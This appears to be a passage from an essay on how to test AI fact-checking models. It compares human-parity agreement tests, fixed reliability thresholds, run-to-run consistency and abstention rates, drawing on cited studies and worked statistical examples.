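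Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of which involved checking the truth of public claims. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets. The models are now old, but the procedure works with any model.

The choice of margin is more debatable. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts partly because their time costs the most. This suits a researcher labelling thousands of texts on a limited budget, but it is harder to defend for verdicts the public will rely on, because the harm from a wrong verdict doesn't depend on what an expert would have charged to avoid it.

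The basic test also has a serious weakness when one label is very common. Suppose that three experts agree on all 100 claims, 90 of them false and 10 true, and that a program prints False every time. The program ties with each expert on 90 claims and loses on 10. Each expert's lead is 0.10, which is reliably below 0.2 (t ≈ −3.3), so the program passes. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving more weight to claims whose majority label is rare. The 10 true claims together then count as much as the 90 false ones, each expert's lead grows to 0.5, and the program fails.

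*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that handles this case without special weights. It calculates α for a panel of people, then recalculates it after replacing one person's label on every item with the model's. With panels of three, the model passes if a bootstrap shows that the loss of α is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − α. In the example with the three experts, α would fall from 1 to 0.47 and the permitted loss would be zero, so the program would fail. The new test also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which suits a newsroom where staff divide up the work.

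Using the Upwork panel's κ of 0.38 in place of α would make the permitted loss about 0.06. If the mix of labels stayed the same, a model would have to match individual fact-checkers on more than about 57% of articles, whereas they matched each other on 63%. The model's margin above 57% would also have to be too large to attribute to chance.

Omar and colleagues checked their test against a set of images with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all their datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompt style, and in 95 when a pass with any of several styles counted. A newsroom that wants to try several prompts should first choose one using claims that aren't in the test, because each extra prompt is another chance to pass by luck.

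In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human α was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human α is at least 0.2. Professional fact-checkers have reached about 0.4 in the panel studies, which is high enough. Both tests compare the model with one person working alone, so passing doesn't show that a model could replace an editorial process like PolitiFact's. It also doesn't show that the model would give the same label if it checked the same claim again.

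### How high to set the bar

Human parity is the most natural standard. If readers accept some disagreement among fact-checkers, it seems odd to demand more agreement from a model. Parity also adjusts to the difficulty of the task. Nakamura and colleagues compared models and people on tasks from 14 studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, their average α was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an α of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, human α averaged 0.28 and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. All these models would have failed a fixed requirement of 0.6 on the harder tasks, even though they agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other.

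Parity with human agreement can be a poor standard. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, experts verifying factual claims reached an α of only 0.39. More experienced fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was open to doubt. For example, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. A model built to match the original experts would have learned to miss such errors. However, the review didn't cover claims that the experts had marked false and the AI judge had marked true, so it doesn't show that the AI judge was better overall.

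Parity is also easy to manipulate, because a company can hire careless annotators and then match them. Calderon and colleagues warn about this and ask researchers to publish how much the annotators agreed with each other.

A fixed threshold such as an α of 0.80 removes that temptation and is simple to apply, but it suits some tasks far better than others. Ke and colleagues used the same pool of professional annotators and the same careful preparation for seven tasks, and Fleiss' κ still ranged from 0.39, for a medical privacy task with only two labels, to 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 categories. Clear rules evidently can't bring every task up to 0.80. No professional panel described so far has come close to that level on truth verdicts, so requiring it between a model and fact-checkers would demand more agreement than fact-checkers reach with one another.

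An α of 0.80 between runs of the same model is achievable, but it doesn't guarantee users any particular level of consistency. Two runs with that α differ on 10% of claims if half the verdicts are False and half are True, but on only about 2% if 95% are False.

A stricter view is that a model should repeat its verdicts almost perfectly because one model serves millions of people. When PolitiFact publishes a rating, every reader sees the same one, however much the editors disagreed beforehand. If 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a rumour and it gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, 5,000 of them will get a different answer. These answers affect what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

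This is a good argument for requiring an AI to give highly consistent verdicts when asked the same question repeatedly. But if the AI's usual verdict on the rumour is wrong, perfect consistency would mislead all 100,000 people instead of 95,000, and nobody would discover the error by asking again. A strict consistency requirement therefore makes sense only alongside a test of accuracy.

The acceptable level could instead depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the harm from a wrong verdict is 50 times the cost of having a person review the claim, and the review would catch the mistake. Publishing without review is then worthwhile only if the model is wrong less than 2% of the time. Where each claim has one correct label, the error rate is at least half the rate at which two runs differ, so a model whose runs differ on more than 4% of claims can't meet this standard. If the harm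 is only five times the cost of a review, perhaps because the newsroom uses the model just to decide what to check first, the limits rise to 20% for errors and 40% for disagreement between runs. This test can rule out a model before anyone has worked out the right answers, but passing it doesn't show that the model is good enough.

Allowing for ambiguity is also reasonable, but a company could declare a claim ambiguous after its model had failed on it. Fact-checkers who aren't part of the comparison could prevent this by identifying the ambiguous claims beforehand. Ke and colleagues use a simple rule based on human disagreement, accepting a model's label if at least two of five annotators chose it. Both labels are therefore acceptable when the annotators split three to two, but only the majority label is when they split four to one.

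The same leniency shouldn't extend to repeated runs of one model. Two fact-checkers can reasonably disagree about whether the 77-cent claim is Mostly True or Mixed, but that doesn't justify a model rating it Mostly True at noon and Mixed an hour later. Both runs could report that the number is accurate and the missing context is disputed.

### Showing the split or declining to answer

Publishing the split in verdicts across ten runs, such as eight False and two Mixed, shows readers that another request might return a different verdict. But a developer shouldn't present that split as an 80% chance that the claim is false, because a model can give the wrong verdict in all ten runs.

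A system can also decline to answer when its verdicts are unstable or its confidence is low. The Lenz data give an idea of the cost. Imagine a service that consulted all five models and answered only when every one of them reported a certain level of confidence:

| Lowest confidence allowed | Claims answered | Any disagreement | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 100% | 63% | 23% |
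| 8 | 68% | 52% | 12% |
| 9 | 45% | 36% | 3% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% | 0% |

Requiring a confidence of at least 9 would remove most of the serious disagreement, but the service would refuse to judge more than half of the claims. The Lenz researchers object that a refusal gives the user nothing, which has some force when refusals are this common. But "unproven" is still better than a forced guess if the reply explains what evidence is missing. Test results should include the share of claims answered next to the agreement rate, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering only the easiest question.

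*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people became more likely to believe false headlines when an earlier chatbot said it was unsure about them. They may have expected a fact-checker to object to anything false. The reply "I found no evidence for this" might avoid that effect better than "I'm not sure", but a developer would need to test both.

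The same experiment shows the harm in labelling true headlines false. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it reduced people's belief in the true ones it mislabelled. Overall, its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did.

An acceptable level has to include a minimum score on true claims. Otherwise, a program that always returns False would pass any test of whether it repeats its verdicts. It would also match 76% of the published verdicts in the 51-language sample of fact-checks, more than the 70% agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact.
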